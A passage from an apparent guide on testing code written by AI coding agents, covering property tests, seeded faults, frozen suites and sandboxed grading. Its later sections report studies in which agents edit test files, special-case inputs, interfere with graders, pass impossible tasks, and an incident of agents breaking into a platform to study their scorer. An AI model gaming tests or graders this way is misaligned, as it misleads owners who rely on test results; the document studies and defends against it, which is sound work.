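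A single false oracle is enough to block a program, so a false-oracle rate of 0.7% is compatible with eight blocked programs out of 15. If each test in a 100-test suite had an independent 0.7% chance of being wrong, about half of such suites would contain at least one wrong test. The measured rate is probably a little low. In two runs, tests required the service to accept passwords containing characters that cannot be encoded. The specification does not settle this, but the reference implementation accepts them, so the tests counted as valid.

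These mistakes wasted time but didn't make any of the builder's programs incorrect. The builder received the failures as examples of wrong behaviour and could reject any that contradicted the specification. An owner who automatically rejected every program that failed a test would have done much worse.

Writing tests from the specification alone also exposed questions about behaviour that the request does not settle. The verifier reported at least one in 91.1% of runs. The researchers had deliberately left five points open in the documents service, including whether the rule to ignore letter case applies beyond the basic English alphabet, and whether an empty idempotency key is valid. The specification-only verifier asked about letter case in four of five runs and about the empty key in three. The builder and the code-in-view verifier never asked about either, perhaps because someone reading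 finished code does not notice a question when the code already implements one answer. Still, no verifier asked whether an administrator may read every document, which was the researchers' own example of an open question.

### Correct programs left part of the argument untested

The builder's programs passed both the visible and the hidden tests in all 15 runs, so the code contained no misreading that a verifier could copy into its tests. The study therefore could not measure the harm that writing tests first is meant to prevent. The code-in-view tests detected slightly more faults than the specification-only tests, but this does not show that it is safe to let a tester see the code. The verifier that saw the code also had the advantage of seeing which small alterations its tests had missed.

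The study did find support for the premise that authors test what they thought of, but extra testing effort may explain part of the result. The verifiers used between 67,000 and 126,000 tokens per run on testing alone, on top of everything the builder had used. A builder told to use that many more tokens on its own tests might have closed some of the gap, but the study had no condition to check this. In addition, the registered comparison involved the combined verifier. The comparison between the specification-only tests and the builder's tests, which matters most for tests written before coding, was exploratory.

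Showing that code misleads models requires experiments in which the code is wrong. In the comparison by Konstantinou and colleagues, models detected fewer faults when they could see the faulty program. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) reports a similar effect. Models given buggy code wrote substantially more tests that confirmed the bug than models given the repaired code. These tests passed on the buggy version and failed on the repaired one. On average, only 2.98% of the tests written from buggy code exposed the bug. The difference between the two kinds of input is more informative than this low figure, because many tests in any good suite never touch a particular bug.

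An owner can't rely on coverage, the proportion of the program's code that the tests run, to spot weak tests. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) reports that when models wrote tests from buggy code, coverage was only weakly correlated with how well the tests detected bugs. For example, a single test that expects 333 three times can run every line of the faulty split_bill without detecting the bug.

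How much this matters depends on how often a coding agent's program is wrong. If a strong builder with a precise specification almost never misreads it, a separate reader has little to catch. But 15 correct programs are too few to show that, because a builder that failed on 18% of such tasks would still have about a 5% chance of 15 successes in a row. The runs also covered only three services, all small and with carefully written requirements, unlike much of what owners send to agents.

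### Agents' tests in real projects

The experiment also gives some reason to trust agents' own tests. The builder's tests caught 85% of faults chosen because simple tests would miss them, and on equipment loans no verifier did better. If agents generally tested this well, an owner might reasonably use a second tester only for risky work.

Two large studies of pull requests (proposed changes that a project reviews before merging) seem to reach opposite conclusions about agents' tests. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim, 2026) examined 86,156 sets of changes to test files by five coding agents and found that 80.2% contained weak checks or none. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) found that only 6.4% of the test methods added in pull requests with agent involvement lacked an oracle, the check that decides whether a test passes, compared with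 10.6% in pull requests without detectable agent involvement.

Much of the disagreement comes from what counts as an oracle. For Milanese and colleagues, a test has an explicit oracle if its own code contains any assertion, an expected error, or a check that the program made a certain call to a mock, a stand-in for another component. Banik and colleagues ask what kind of check it is. They count a check as strong if it compares values or looks for a particular error, type or content. A check that a result exists, a bare true-or-false assertion, and a check on a mock all count as weak. So does a comparison with a saved snapshot of earlier output. Applied to tests of split_bill, the two definitions give these results:

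| What the test does | Milanese and colleagues | Banik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Runs split_bill and checks nothing | No oracle | Weak |
| Checks that split_bill returned something | Oracle | Weak |
| Checks only that split_bill called a stand-in for a currency converter | Oracle | Weak |
| Expects 334, 333 and 333 | Oracle | Strong |
| Expects 333, 333 and 333 | Oracle | Strong |

The bottom row shows why neither study can settle whether agents' tests are good evidence. Both classify a check by its form, so they can't distinguish a correct test from one based on the same misreading of the request as the program. Banik and colleagues acknowledge that an equality check may check the wrong property.

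The definitions do not explain the whole difference, since counting mock checks and snapshots as strong would change the 80.2% by less than one percentage point. The studies also examined different units of code. Milanese and colleagues looked at complete new test methods in Java, while Banik and colleagues looked at the lines that a pull request added to a test file, across many languages. If an agent edits one input in a file full of good assertions, the added lines may contain no check. This problem does not arise for newly created files, where the proportion with strong checks ranged from 18% for OpenAI Codex to 67% for Claude Code. The samples differ too, because Banik and colleagues' data end in July 2025 and include rejected pull requests, whereas Milanese and colleagues' data run to April 2026 and include only merged ones.

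The 80.2% does not show that agents test worse than people, because Banik and colleagues had no human comparison group. Milanese and colleagues compared pull requests by agents and people within the same projects. They found little overall difference in the structure of the tests that the two groups add, except that agents' tests more often included an oracle. That difference may be partly an artefact, because people more often move their checks into separate helper functions, which the study did not count. But matching human developers would not make an agent's own tests strong evidence, because a person who misreads a request can also put the same misreading into both the code and its tests.

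Banik and colleagues found that agents' changes to test files contained strong checks in 24.9% of cases when the pull request was about testing, and in 18.2% when it was about adding a feature. This fits the idea that testing goes better as a separate task, but it is only a correlation, and different tasks may call for different tests.

There is less evidence on whether agents weaken tests to fit their code. Milanese and colleagues counted existing tests that had an explicit oracle before a pull request and none after it. This happened to 0.79% of the tests modified with agent involvement and 0.49% of the other modified tests. The cases were concentrated in a few projects, and the researchers decline to conclude that agents remove oracles more or less often than people do. Merged pull requests would not reveal most edits that weaken a test. If an agent writes a test and alters it before proposing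 the change, only the final version appears, as a new test. If an agent changes the expected values in an existing test from 334, 333 and 333 to 333 three times, the test still has an oracle, so this count would miss the edit.

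## How tests are built from a request

Whoever writes tests from a request, whether a person or a separate model, has to turn a few sentences of ordinary language into checks that a computer can run. The work has seven steps:

1. Split the request into claims that a test can check separately.
2. Fix the public interface, meaning the functions, commands or web addresses that the tests will call.
3. Choose an oracle for each claim.
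4. Write the tests.
5. Review each test against the request alone.
6. Check the whole suite on programs that the tester knows to be right or wrong.
7. Freeze the suite and record exactly what it contains.

### From sentences to claims

The request for split_bill is a single sentence, but it contains four claims:

| Words in the request | Claim a test can check |
|---|---|
| "returns each share" | There is one share per person |
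| "in whole cents" | Every share is a whole number |
| "divides a bill" | The shares add up to the total |
| "as evenly as possible" | The largest and smallest shares differ by at most one cent |

When a total is divided as evenly as possible, no two shares differ by more than one cent. If two shares differed by two cents or more, moving one cent from the larger to the smaller would make the division more even without changing the total.

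Together, the four claims determine the shares except for their order. Dividing the total in cents by the number of people, n, gives a quotient q and a remainder r smaller than n. Since the shares are whole cents and differ by at most one, each must be either k or k + 1 for some whole number k. If j people pay k + 1, with j smaller than n, the total is nk + j, so k = q and j = r. This means r people pay q + 1 cents and everybody else pays q. For 1000 cents and three people, q is 333 and r is 1, so the shares are 334, 333 and 333.

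The request doesn't specify who pays the extra cent, so the tests should accept the shares in any order. It also doesn't specify what should happen with zero people or a negative total. The tester lists these two cases as open questions and writes no tests for them until the owner decides.

In the study of Linux utilities, Shafique and colleagues split much longer texts in a similar way. For grep, a program that searches files for patterns, they turned about 17 pages of documentation into a checklist with one entry per documented behaviour. They also used public tests where these existed, because such tests often cover edge cases that are hard to extract from a manual, but some of the tests required behaviour that the manuals did not document. At the design stage, agents listed the points that a manual left unclear, and a human operator decided them. Many other ambiguities appeared only during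 coding, when features interacted, so even a systematic first reading will miss some.

A checklist entry names a behaviour but not how thoroughly to test it. Sion and April propose a more demanding document, which they call a Verification Contract. For each requirement it lists guarantees, which are claims that a test could show to be false, and the evidence that each guarantee needs. One of their examples is the requirement that users can read only the documents they own, which has four guarantees:

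- The service returns no document to anybody who has not logged in.
- No request by one user returns another user's document, whether the request is direct or goes through a list, a search, pagination or an export.
- The service rejects an expired login token.
- It never returns a deleted document.

The evidence consists of tests over random sequences of requests, attempts with random document identifiers, and faults deliberately added to the permission checks. The tests must detect every one of these faults. The contract also records an open question about whether an administrator may read every document.

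The second guarantee shows why this is worth the effort, because a tester who had only the one-sentence requirement might try to open another user's document directly but never think of the export function. An agent may draft the contract, but a person has to approve it before any code exists. Sion and April argue that people can keep up with these approvals because the contract grows with the number of requirements and risks, not the amount of code. That is plausible but untested. In their experiment the verifiers worked directly from the specification, so the detection rates reported earlier don't show whether a contract helps.

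### What the tests may call

The request for split_bill names the function and its arguments but doesn't specify whether the shares come back as a list or another kind of sequence. A careful test therefore converts the result to a sorted list before any comparison.

Larger programs need a fuller description. *BACKENDFORGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 56 web services modelled on real applications such as budgeting tools and online shops. Each task has a plain-language description and an OpenAPI contract, which is a machine-readable list of the service's addresses, the data they accept and return, and the status codes they use. The agent has to write the service in Python but can choose its own framework, database and internal design. A test that looked inside the database would reject services that meet the contract but store their data differently, so the tests communicate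 with the running service only through the addresses in the contract.

The tester also has to decide whether to simulate the other systems that the program depends on. *CodeMeepo* (2026), which describes a group of agents that migrate existing software, does not allow simulated systems in acceptance tests, because the purpose is to observe the program as it will run in practice. BackendForge uses simulated calendar, delivery and payment services in five tasks, since real ones could make the results vary from run to run. This is fair to the agent because the task description gives the address of each simulated service and the messages it exchanges, so the agent does not have to guess the interface that the tests depend on.

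### Forms of oracle

An owner can quickly tell whether they agree with an expected value, such as 334, 333 and 333, but somebody has to work one out for every input.

A property is a statement that should hold for every correct output. The tester writes it once, and a tool generates many inputs and checks the property on each. This is property-based testing, which a tool called QuickCheck introduced in 2000 and a library called Hypothesis brought to Python. With Hypothesis, the four claims about split_bill fit into one test:

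```python
@given(total=integers(0, 100_000), people=integers(1, 20))
def test_split_bill(total, people):
    shares = list(split_bill(total, people))
    assert len(shares) == people
    assert all(share == int(share) for share in shares)
    assert sum(shares) == total
    assert max(shares) - min(shares) <= 1
```

The first line describes the inputs to generate, which are totals of up to 100,000 cents and groups of up to 20 people. Nobody has to calculate the correct shares for any of these inputs. When the test fails, Hypothesis looks for a simpler input that also fails, which makes the fault easier to understand.

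Sometimes a tester cannot easily judge one output but knows how the outputs of several runs should be related. For example, a hotel search that returns over a thousand results is hard to check by hand, but if the tester repeats it with a price limit, every result should also appear in the first list. T. Y. Chen named such checks metamorphic tests in 1998. For split_bill, adding one cent to the bill should raise exactly one share by exactly one cent when the tester compares the sorted lists of shares. A program that drops the remainder fails this test between 1000 and 1001 cents, because none of its three shares changes. However, a consistently wrong program can pass a metamorphic test. A program that adds a cent to every bill before dividing it correctly would always pass this one.

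Unlike split_bill, many programs behave differently depending on earlier operations. Suppose the owner also wants a service that collects the shares, where each person pays once and the service refunds only payments it has received. The tester can write a small model with three states for each share (unpaid, paid and refunded) and the permitted steps between them. A tool then generates sequences of operations and compares the service with the model after each step. The service should refuse a second payment and any refund requested before payment. Sion and April recommend model-based tests for requirements of this kind and mention the same two forbidden steps. Writing the model also raises the question of whether somebody can pay again after a refund, which the tester might otherwise overlook.

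Finally, a test can check for a forbidden outcome, such as a request that returns another user's document. The test can be written without specifying which documents a search should find, because it only checks who owns the ones returned. But a service that never returned anything would pass, so the suite also needs a test that users can open their own documents.

None of these forms guarantees that a test comes from the request. For example, a property that a tester copied from the faulty split_bill could run on thousands of inputs and never detect the missing cents. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a literature review, therefore sorts oracles by the source of their authority. Only one of the seven sources depends on an external description of the intended behaviour.

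### Properties from the request and from the code

*Spec-Driven PBT* (Shukla, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the source of a property matters, using 25 applications that coding agents had built from product descriptions. One testing agent first wrote properties from the description, without looking at the code. It then read the code to find inputs that might violate them, and could add more properties. A second testing agent, running on the same model, had only the code.

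| | Description first | Code only |
|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 566 | 1,384 |
| Tests linked to at least one candidate bug | 34% | 13% |
| Candidate bugs found | 126 | 113 |
| Candidate bugs the other agent missed | 56 | 43 |

Together, the two agents found 169 distinct candidate bugs, but only 70 were found by both. The bugs that only the first agent found were mostly wrong calculations and mishandled states, such as impossible transitions or outdated data. Almost half of the bugs that only the second agent found involved malformed or oversized input. This makes sense, since a product description covers what users do, while code shows a tester where unusual input might cause errors.

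The comparison does not isolate the effect of the description, because the two agents' instructions also differed. When the researchers matched the instructions more closely and made the first agent freeze its properties before it saw any code, it found fewer candidate bugs than the agent that had only the code, but the mix was still markedly different. Frozen tests can likewise catch faults that tests written from the code would miss, but an owner who relies on them alone will probably overlook others. This supports Sion and April's suggestion to add a second set of tests once the program exists.

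It's also uncertain how many of the candidate bugs are real, because a model judged them and the researchers checked only a sample of 25 by hand. The model linked 186 of the 193 failing tests from the code-only agent to a bug. That agent was adapted from Agentic-PBT, whose developers reviewed 50 of its alarms themselves. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (2026) reports that they judged only 28 to be real bugs, even though the 50 came from the alarms a model had ranked highest. The newly built applications may have contained more bugs, or the model may have judged more leniently than the developers did.

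### A suite for split_bill

The table shows whether each of six wrong versions of split_bill passes three tests with expected values and the property test above. The expected values are 300, 300 and 300 for 900 cents; 334, 333 and 333 for 1000 cents; and 334, 334 and 333 for 1001 cents. Each set of values can be in any order.

| Wrong program | Its answer for 1001 cents and three people | Test with 900 cents | Test with 1000 cents | Test with 1001 cents | Claim that the property test finds violated |
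|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | None | Caught | Caught | Caught | All of them |
| Drops the remainder | 333, 333, 333 | Missed | Caught | Caught | Shares add up to the total |
| Rounds every share up | 334, 334, 334 | Missed | Caught | Caught | Shares add up to the total |
| Returns exact fractions | 333⅔ each | Missed | Caught | Caught | Whole cents |
| Gives the whole remainder to one person | 335, 333, 333 | Missed | Missed | Caught | Shares differ by at most one cent |
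| Always divides among three people | 334, 334, 333 | Missed | Missed | Missed | One share per person |

The test with 1000 cents leaves a remainder of only one cent, so a program that gives the whole remainder to one person passes. With 1001 cents, two cents are left over, and the same program returns 335, 333 and 333 when it should have given the second cent to somebody else. The three tests with expected values also all involve three people, so they don't cover other group sizes.

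Every wrong program except the one that does nothing violates exactly one of the four claims. A tester who left any claim out of the property test would therefore miss at least one of these programs, no matter how many inputs the tool generated.

Generated inputs can also miss faults. The program that gives the whole remainder to one person is wrong only when at least two cents are left over. With three people, this happens for one total in three, so a test with ten random totals would miss the fault about 2% of the time. With two people, it never happens, so no total would reveal the fault. It is therefore sensible to keep the test with 1001 cents, even though the property test covers the same fault. The owner can also understand that test without reading code.

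### Expected values from a model

When a model writes the tests, the expected outputs are the part most likely to be wrong. *Nexus* (Huang, Du and colleagues, 2025) examined the incorrect tests that GPT-4.1-nano wrote from descriptions of functions. On each of seven benchmarks, about 80% or more of these tests had a wrong expected output, and the rest had an invalid input.

Nexus tries to correct such errors in three stages. First, a model proposes an expected value for each input. Four agents then discuss the proposals. One compares them with the description, one considers edge cases, one checks general properties of the output, and one works through a likely algorithm by hand. Finally, a model writes a program from the description, and Nexus checks the proposed values against the program's output. When a value doesn't match, Nexus gives the error to a model, which revises the value, for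 up to five rounds.

With GPT-4.1-mini, this raised the proportion of correct expected values on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from 80.24% to 93.69%. The discussion alone raised it to 91.68%. On LiveCodeBench, whose problems are harder, the discussion made practically no difference, but running the values against a program raised accuracy from about 45% to 56.71% (the paper's abstract gives 57.73%).

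These figures are for individual expected values, but an owner who uses tests to accept or reject a program needs every value to be right. With Nexus, all 20 expected values were correct for 65.85% of the HumanEval problems, up from 27.44%. For about a third of the problems, a correct program would still have failed the tests.

Agreement between a value and a program is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a model wrote both from the same description. If the model misread the description when writing the program, the revision stage could replace a correct value with a wrong one. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the program may be imperfect. A disagreement is still useful, but it would be safer to treat it as a reason to reread the request than as proof that the test is wrong.

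*Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) found even lower accuracy for two small open models. Their expected values matched those of a panel of accepted programs in only 28% to 59% of cases, even though the comparison used only inputs on which the whole panel agreed. Larger recent models seem to do much better, judging by the low false-oracle rates in Sion and April's experiment, though not all of those tests relied on expected values. Where the claims allow it, testing a property avoids the problem because there is no expected value to calculate.

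### Reviewing each test

A carefully written test can still check something nobody asked for. In BackendForge, one agent drafted tests from the description and the OpenAPI contract, and another reviewed each test against only those two documents. The reviewer was to keep a test only if the documents stated the requirement or necessarily implied it. It was to reject tests for plausible behaviour that the documents did not mention, such as a particular order of results, a default page size or an ambiguous status code. It was also forbidden to rely on what similar products or frameworks usually do.

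Guo and colleagues illustrate the problem with a request to delete something that does not exist. A service might return status code 404, meaning "not found", or it might return 204, which reports success, because the item is gone either way. Both are common, so a test that accepts only one of them adds a hidden requirement unless the documents specify which code to return.

Applied to split_bill, the same rules give these decisions:

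| Proposed test | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The shares of 1000 cents add up to 1000 | Keep | The function "divides a bill" |
| Nobody has a negative share of a positive bill | Keep | This follows from the four claims |
| The first person pays the extra cent | Reject | The request gives no order |
| A bill for zero people causes an error | Reject | This is an open point |
| The result is a list | Reject | Another sequence of shares would also satisfy the request |

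In a later round, the test agent looked for tests that the first set had missed and had to supply the passage that supported each one. This is useful for human testers too, because a guess is easier to notice when the tester has to name the sentence it came from. The reviewer should not see the coding agent's code, for the same reason that the tester should not.

The review left 7,250 test items, about 130 per service. Guo and colleagues finalized them before anyone built a reference implementation, so the tests would not be tailored to one program.

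### Testing the tests

A test suite is a program and can have bugs. Before the coding agent starts, the tester can find many of them by running the suite on programs whose quality is already known.

The first is an empty program, which has the right function names but does nothing. Every test of new behaviour should fail on it. A test that passes either checks nothing useful or is useful only alongside another test, like the check for other users' documents. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026) examined 14,320 tests written by models and found that 1,073 were placeholders whose assertions tested nothing of substance. When an agent modifies existing software, the old version takes the place of the empty program, and only the tests of the requested change should fail on it.

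The tester should also look at why a test fails, because a test with a typing error fails on an empty program too. Sion and April's harness crashed on every test with a list of inputs, so those tests would have passed a check that they fail on an empty program. Sion and April conclude that a harness should reject tests it cannot run instead of reporting them as failures of the program.

The second is a reference implementation, on which every test should pass. Running the tests on it exposes broken tests, wrong expected values and tests that contradict each other. In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, another 623 tests had expectations that conflicted with the reference, which measuring coverage would not have revealed.

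A reference can be much simpler than the program the agent will write. For split_bill, it could hand out the cents one at a time, going around the table until none are left. This would be slow for large bills, but it is easy to see that the result is right. For bigger projects, a second agent can write a reference from the same request, or the owner can write one for only the riskiest parts.

#### Seeded faults

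A suite that fails on an empty program and passes on a correct one may still miss most real mistakes. To check, the tester introduces one small error into a copy of the reference and runs the suite again. If all the tests pass, the tester adds one that catches the error, then repeats the process with another error. The table of wrong split_bill programs was made this way. *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation* (2026) applies the same standard to individual oracles, counting one as accurate only if it fails on the faulty version of a program and passes on the correct one.

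Some changes to the reference leave it correct. If the tester alters it so that the last person pays the extra cent instead of the first, the program still satisfies the request, and a test that fails on it is wrong. So it helps to run the tests on different but correct programs as well. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did this for some of the tasks in its benchmark, FeatureLoop, using both valid alternatives and deliberately faulty versions. Human reviewers also had four coding models attempt each task and examined the results for defects in the tests that the reference had not exposed.

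Seeded faults might have exposed the weak tests for the text viewer `less`. Eleven options that had no effect passed both the tests and four rounds of review by agents. If somebody had disabled the effect of one of these options in a working version of `less`, the tests would still have passed, which would have made the gap obvious. Shafique and colleagues suggest a separate review that distinguishes tests of whether a program accepts an option from tests of what the option does.

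The agents' final programs nonetheless had fewer distinct failures than the existing human-written utilities when the researchers ran random and mutated input through both. Of the 24 failures found, 19 were in the human-written versions and five in the agents'. The researchers had prohibited the agents from using this technique so that it would remain an independent check. But it detects only crashes and hangs. It would miss a program that silently ignores an option, so good results on random input cannot make up for weak tests of what the manual describes.

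#### What a reference can wrongly bring in

A reference implementation has to do something in every situation, including those the request leaves open. Suppose the reference for split_bill returns an empty list for zero people. A test that requires an empty list will then pass, and the tester may take this as confirmation that the test is justified. But the pass shows only that the test is consistent with one program, and justifying the test still requires checking the request. Sion and April had this problem with the tests of unusual passwords.

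If the tester copies expected values from a reference program, any mistake in that program becomes a mistake in the tests. Ron and colleagues used a reference program to judge the outputs of all their other programs, but they first checked it with its own 82 tests, which covered the known boundary cases.

It also matters who writes the reference and what they have seen. If the tester writes it, the tests and the reference may contain the same misreading. In FeatureLoop, separate authors wrote the tests and the reference from one specification, in separate workspaces, so a conflict between them could reveal a misreading by either. In BackendForge, an agent repaired the reference until it passed all the tests. The agent could flag a test that the documents did not support, but a wrong test it didn't flag would have led to a wrong reference. A reference built this way shows that one program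 can satisfy all the tests, but it is weaker evidence that each test is right.

#### How much a reviewed suite can miss

Guo and colleagues also used the references to look for gaps in their tests. The test agent proposed new tests that the current reference failed, the reviewer decided whether the documents supported them, and the code agent repaired the reference where necessary. This added 640 items (8.8%) to the original 7,250.

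GPT-5.5 produced a fully passing service for 55.4% of the tasks with the original tests, but for only 28.6% once the new tests were added. For Claude Opus 4.7, the rate fell from 58.9% to 17.9%. About half of the GPT-5.5 services that had passed around 130 reviewed tests each therefore failed a few of the added ones. Some of the added tests may be wrong, and the repaired references cannot rule this out. But the kinds of test that the agent added suggest that the original suite had real gaps. Tests of the state of stored data made up only 2.4% of the original items but 19.7% of the added ones, and tests of permissions made up 14.4% and 29.8%.

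A tester who goes through a specification address by address tends to write many tests of single requests and few of how one request affects the next. An owner without a reference can still correct for this by going through the list of claims a second time and looking for those that involve several users or several steps.

### Freezing the suite

When the suite has passed these checks, the owner freezes it. The owner should save the tests with the exact text of the request, the open points, the settings of any input generator, and the versions of the harness and other tools, because the same tests may give a different result if any of these changes. For property tests, the owner should also save the random seed, a number from which the tool can generate the same inputs again. Without it, a failure may be impossible to reproduce.

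A convenient way to record the files' contents is to compute a hash of each one, a short code that changes if even one character does. Sion and April registered the hashes of all their frozen files before the main runs. The owner should store the hashes where the coding agent cannot write, since an agent that could replace both a test and its hash would leave no trace. Even then, a hash only reveals that a file has changed and does not prevent an agent from changing or reading it.

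## Keeping the tests out of the agent's reach

Something outside the model has to prevent the agent from changing frozen tests. A hash cannot do this, and neither can an instruction to leave the tests alone.

### Requests and constraints

The model reads an instruction such as "Do not edit the tests" along with everything else in its context, and may or may not follow it. Anthropic explains in the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, that instructions influence what the model tries to do, but only permission rules, which the surrounding software enforces, change what it can do. Anthropic also describes CLAUDE.md, the file where a project's owner keeps standing instructions for the agent, as context rather than enforced configuration.

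*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, compared a one-page file of rules with a gate, a filter that blocks forbidden requests to a simulated web service. On the experiment's tasks, a rule calling for idempotency keys turned out to conflict with another rule telling the agent to do exactly what the task asked. Three of the four agents did what the task asked. The fourth, OpenAI's Codex CLI, followed the idempotency rule, and its pass rate on hidden tests fell from 99.0% without the file to 67.7% with it.

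The gate did not depend on how an agent interpreted the rules. Agents attempted forbidden requests in 5 of the 90 steps that ran behind it, and it blocked them all. Three of those steps had no rules file and two had one, which is too few to show whether the file made a difference. The study did not cover edits to test files, but instructions about tests are also open to interpretation.

File permissions can prevent the agent from changing the tests, whatever it decides, by letting its user account read them but not write to them. The restriction has to cover every route to the files, including the agent's editing tool and the commands it runs. It also has to cover the folder, because permission to write in a folder can be enough to delete or replace a file that the agent can't edit.

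The owner's system can also let the agent edit the test files while it works, then overwrite them with the frozen versions before the final run. Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Agent?*, show that this matters even when nobody has asked an agent to cheat. They graded 1,374 ordinary attempts at programming tasks twice, once with each benchmark's own grader and once with a stricter one that always used the original tests. The results differed on 18 attempts. In 12 of these, the agent had changed test files to fit its own code or had added tests that did not compile, and the benchmark's grader ran the agent's versions.

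Restoring the tests is not always enough, because they depend on other things in the agent's environment, such as installed tools and settings. The table lists the common protections from weakest to strongest, assuming that each row keeps the protections above it.

| Protection | What it adds | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction not to edit the tests | Makes edits less likely | The agent edits them anyway |
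| Read-only tests, or originals restored before the final run | The owner's tests decide the result | Changes elsewhere in the environment affect the run |
| Tests run on a copy of the work in a fresh environment | Only the submitted files can affect the run | The submitted code interferes with the tests that run beside it |
| Outputs judged outside the environment that runs the program | The program cannot report its own success | The program gives right answers only for the tested inputs |

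Hiding the tests, the protection against special-casing, is a separate decision that an owner can combine with any constraint in the table.

### Running the tests on a copy

The strongest arrangement in common use separates the place where the agent works from the place where the tests run:

1. When the agent reports that it has finished, the owner's system stops its environment, so nothing that the agent started is still running.
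2. The system copies out the files that belong to the work. It leaves behind the agent's copies of the tests, any tools it installed and any settings it changed outside those files.
3. The system adds these files to a clean copy of the project in a fresh environment, together with the frozen tests and the recorded versions of the harness and other tools.
4. It runs the tests there, without a network connection, and stores the result where the agent cannot write.

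In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) ran each agent without network access in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and processes. Once the container had stopped, the system copied out the agent's files and ran hidden tests on the copy in fresh containers that the agent never had access to. Dhuri instead kept the hidden tests where the agent's user account could not read them, then searched every transcript and set of changes for signs that an agent had reached them. The search flagged 6 of 807 records, all false alarms. An owner can do the same kind of search after a run with little effort.

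Even in a fresh environment, the agent's code could in principle affect what a test reports, because a test usually loads the program and calls it, so the submitted code runs alongside the code that checks it. Houlamy and colleagues' grader, SplitBench, avoids this by running the program separately from the code that judges its output. For split_bill, a trusted grader would keep the expected shares and send only the numbers 1000 and 3 to the environment that holds the program. A small helper there would call split_bill and send back the result, which the grader would compare with 334, 333 and 333. If the program sent back a message that all tests had passed, the grader would mark it as a wrong answer.

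SplitBench also limits the size and format of the returned output, so that strange results cannot crash the grader. It runs each test, or each group of tests that the original benchmark ran together, in its own fresh environment, so that one cannot affect the next. When a test uses random inputs, the grader draws them from a secret seed. The agent therefore cannot predict them even if it has read all the grading code.

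Separating the tests from the agent is fairly practical. Coding agents converted 180 of the 202 tasks in two public benchmarks to the new format, at a median cost of about $10 per task. When the researchers graded attempts with both the old and new graders, the two agreed 98.7% of the time, which suggests that the extra separation rarely changes the verdict on ordinary work. It makes much more difference when an agent is trying to defeat the grader. Houlamy and colleagues instructed an agent to pass the original benchmarks without solving the tasks, and it succeeded in 71 of the 96 attempts it completed. SplitBench rejected 55 of those 71. The model's own safeguards interfered with most of the other attempts, so these numbers can't be used to estimate a general rate.

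Agents may sometimes take an interest in the grader without being told to. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently in large part to understand how their evaluation's scorer worked.

For a small project, running frozen tests on a copy is probably enough. The owner can save the further separation for work where a false pass would do serious harm. SplitBench cannot judge whether a program is fast enough or grade a task whose result is a running service. For 87 tasks, it still accepts the reported results of regression tests, because converting thousands of them would have cost too much. It also assumes that the containers are secure.

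Mistakes in the setup can undo any of these protections. One converted task had the expected answer in a comment in the grading code. Dhuri accidentally left access keys for four AI providers in every agent's environment. Somebody who looked through what the agent could reach before starting the run could have seen both mistakes.

### When the tests contradict the request

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often agents put passing the tests ahead of following the request, using tasks where they can't do both. It takes 349 tasks from SWE-bench and 103 harder problems from LiveCodeBench and makes two impossible versions of each. The "one-off" version changes one expected value. For split_bill, that would mean expecting 335, 333 and 333 for 1000 cents. The "conflicting" version keeps the original check and adds one that contradicts it, so the tests would require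 both 334, 333, 333 and 335, 333, 333 for the same bill.

The researchers told the agents to follow the written specification if it conflicted with the tests, and not to modify the tests. A correct program fails the altered tests, so an agent can pass only by changing the tests or by writing code that departs from the specification. Every pass is therefore a violation, which the researchers can identify without judging the agent's intentions.

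This depends on the altered tests being impossible to pass. A language model altered them, so Zhong and colleagues checked the SWE-bench ones by running them on the project's accepted fix and on the unchanged project. They discarded a task if either passed, which removed 8.8% of the one-off versions and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. They could not do this check for LiveCodeBench, which has no standard solutions.

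GPT-5, the strongest model tested, passed 76% of the one-off tasks and 54% of the conflicting tasks from SWE-bench, but only 2.9% of the one-off tasks from LiveCodeBench. These are 2025 models, so the numbers are best read as a historical baseline. They also don't measure how often agents take such shortcuts in ordinary work, where an honest solution exists. Agents do take them on solvable tasks, though. When the researchers examined some suspicious passes on the unaltered benchmarks, most involved edited tests or special-casing. Agents also committed more violations on the impossible versions of easy tasks than on those of hard ones, so the tests are worth protecting even when the task is easy.

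#### Full access, read-only access and hidden tests

Those results come from agents that could read and write the test files. Zhong and colleagues also ran the SWE-bench tasks with read-only tests, restoring the originals before scoring, and with hidden tests.

Making the tests read-only prevented violations that relied on editing them, and agents did as well on the unaltered tasks as they did with full access. How much this helped depended on the model. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, more than 79% of the violations by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder involved changing the tests, so Claude Opus 4.1 improved a great deal. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of shortcuts, including special-casing and interfering with how the test compared values, and read-only access doesn't prevent either of those.

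Hiding the tests reduced violations almost to zero. Most of the remaining passes seemed to come from code that the agent had made flexible enough to handle unexpected tests. But agents also solved fewer of the unaltered tasks when they couldn't see the tests. Part of that loss may be specific to SWE-bench, since some of its tests require details that aren't in the issue, such as the exact wording of the scikit-learn warning described earlier. An agent that can read the tests can find those details there. Hiding tests written from the request should lower the solve rate less, because the agent already has the request.

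#### Better instructions, and a way to stop

Instructions can greatly reduce violations, but they can't enforce compliance. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 committed violations 92% of the time under loose instructions and 1% of the time under strict ones, which told it to stop and explain if a test contradicted the documented behaviour. For o3, the rate under the strict instructions was still 33%. The wording made less difference on the larger SWE-bench tasks, where loosening it raised GPT-5's rate on the conflicting tasks from 54% to 66%.

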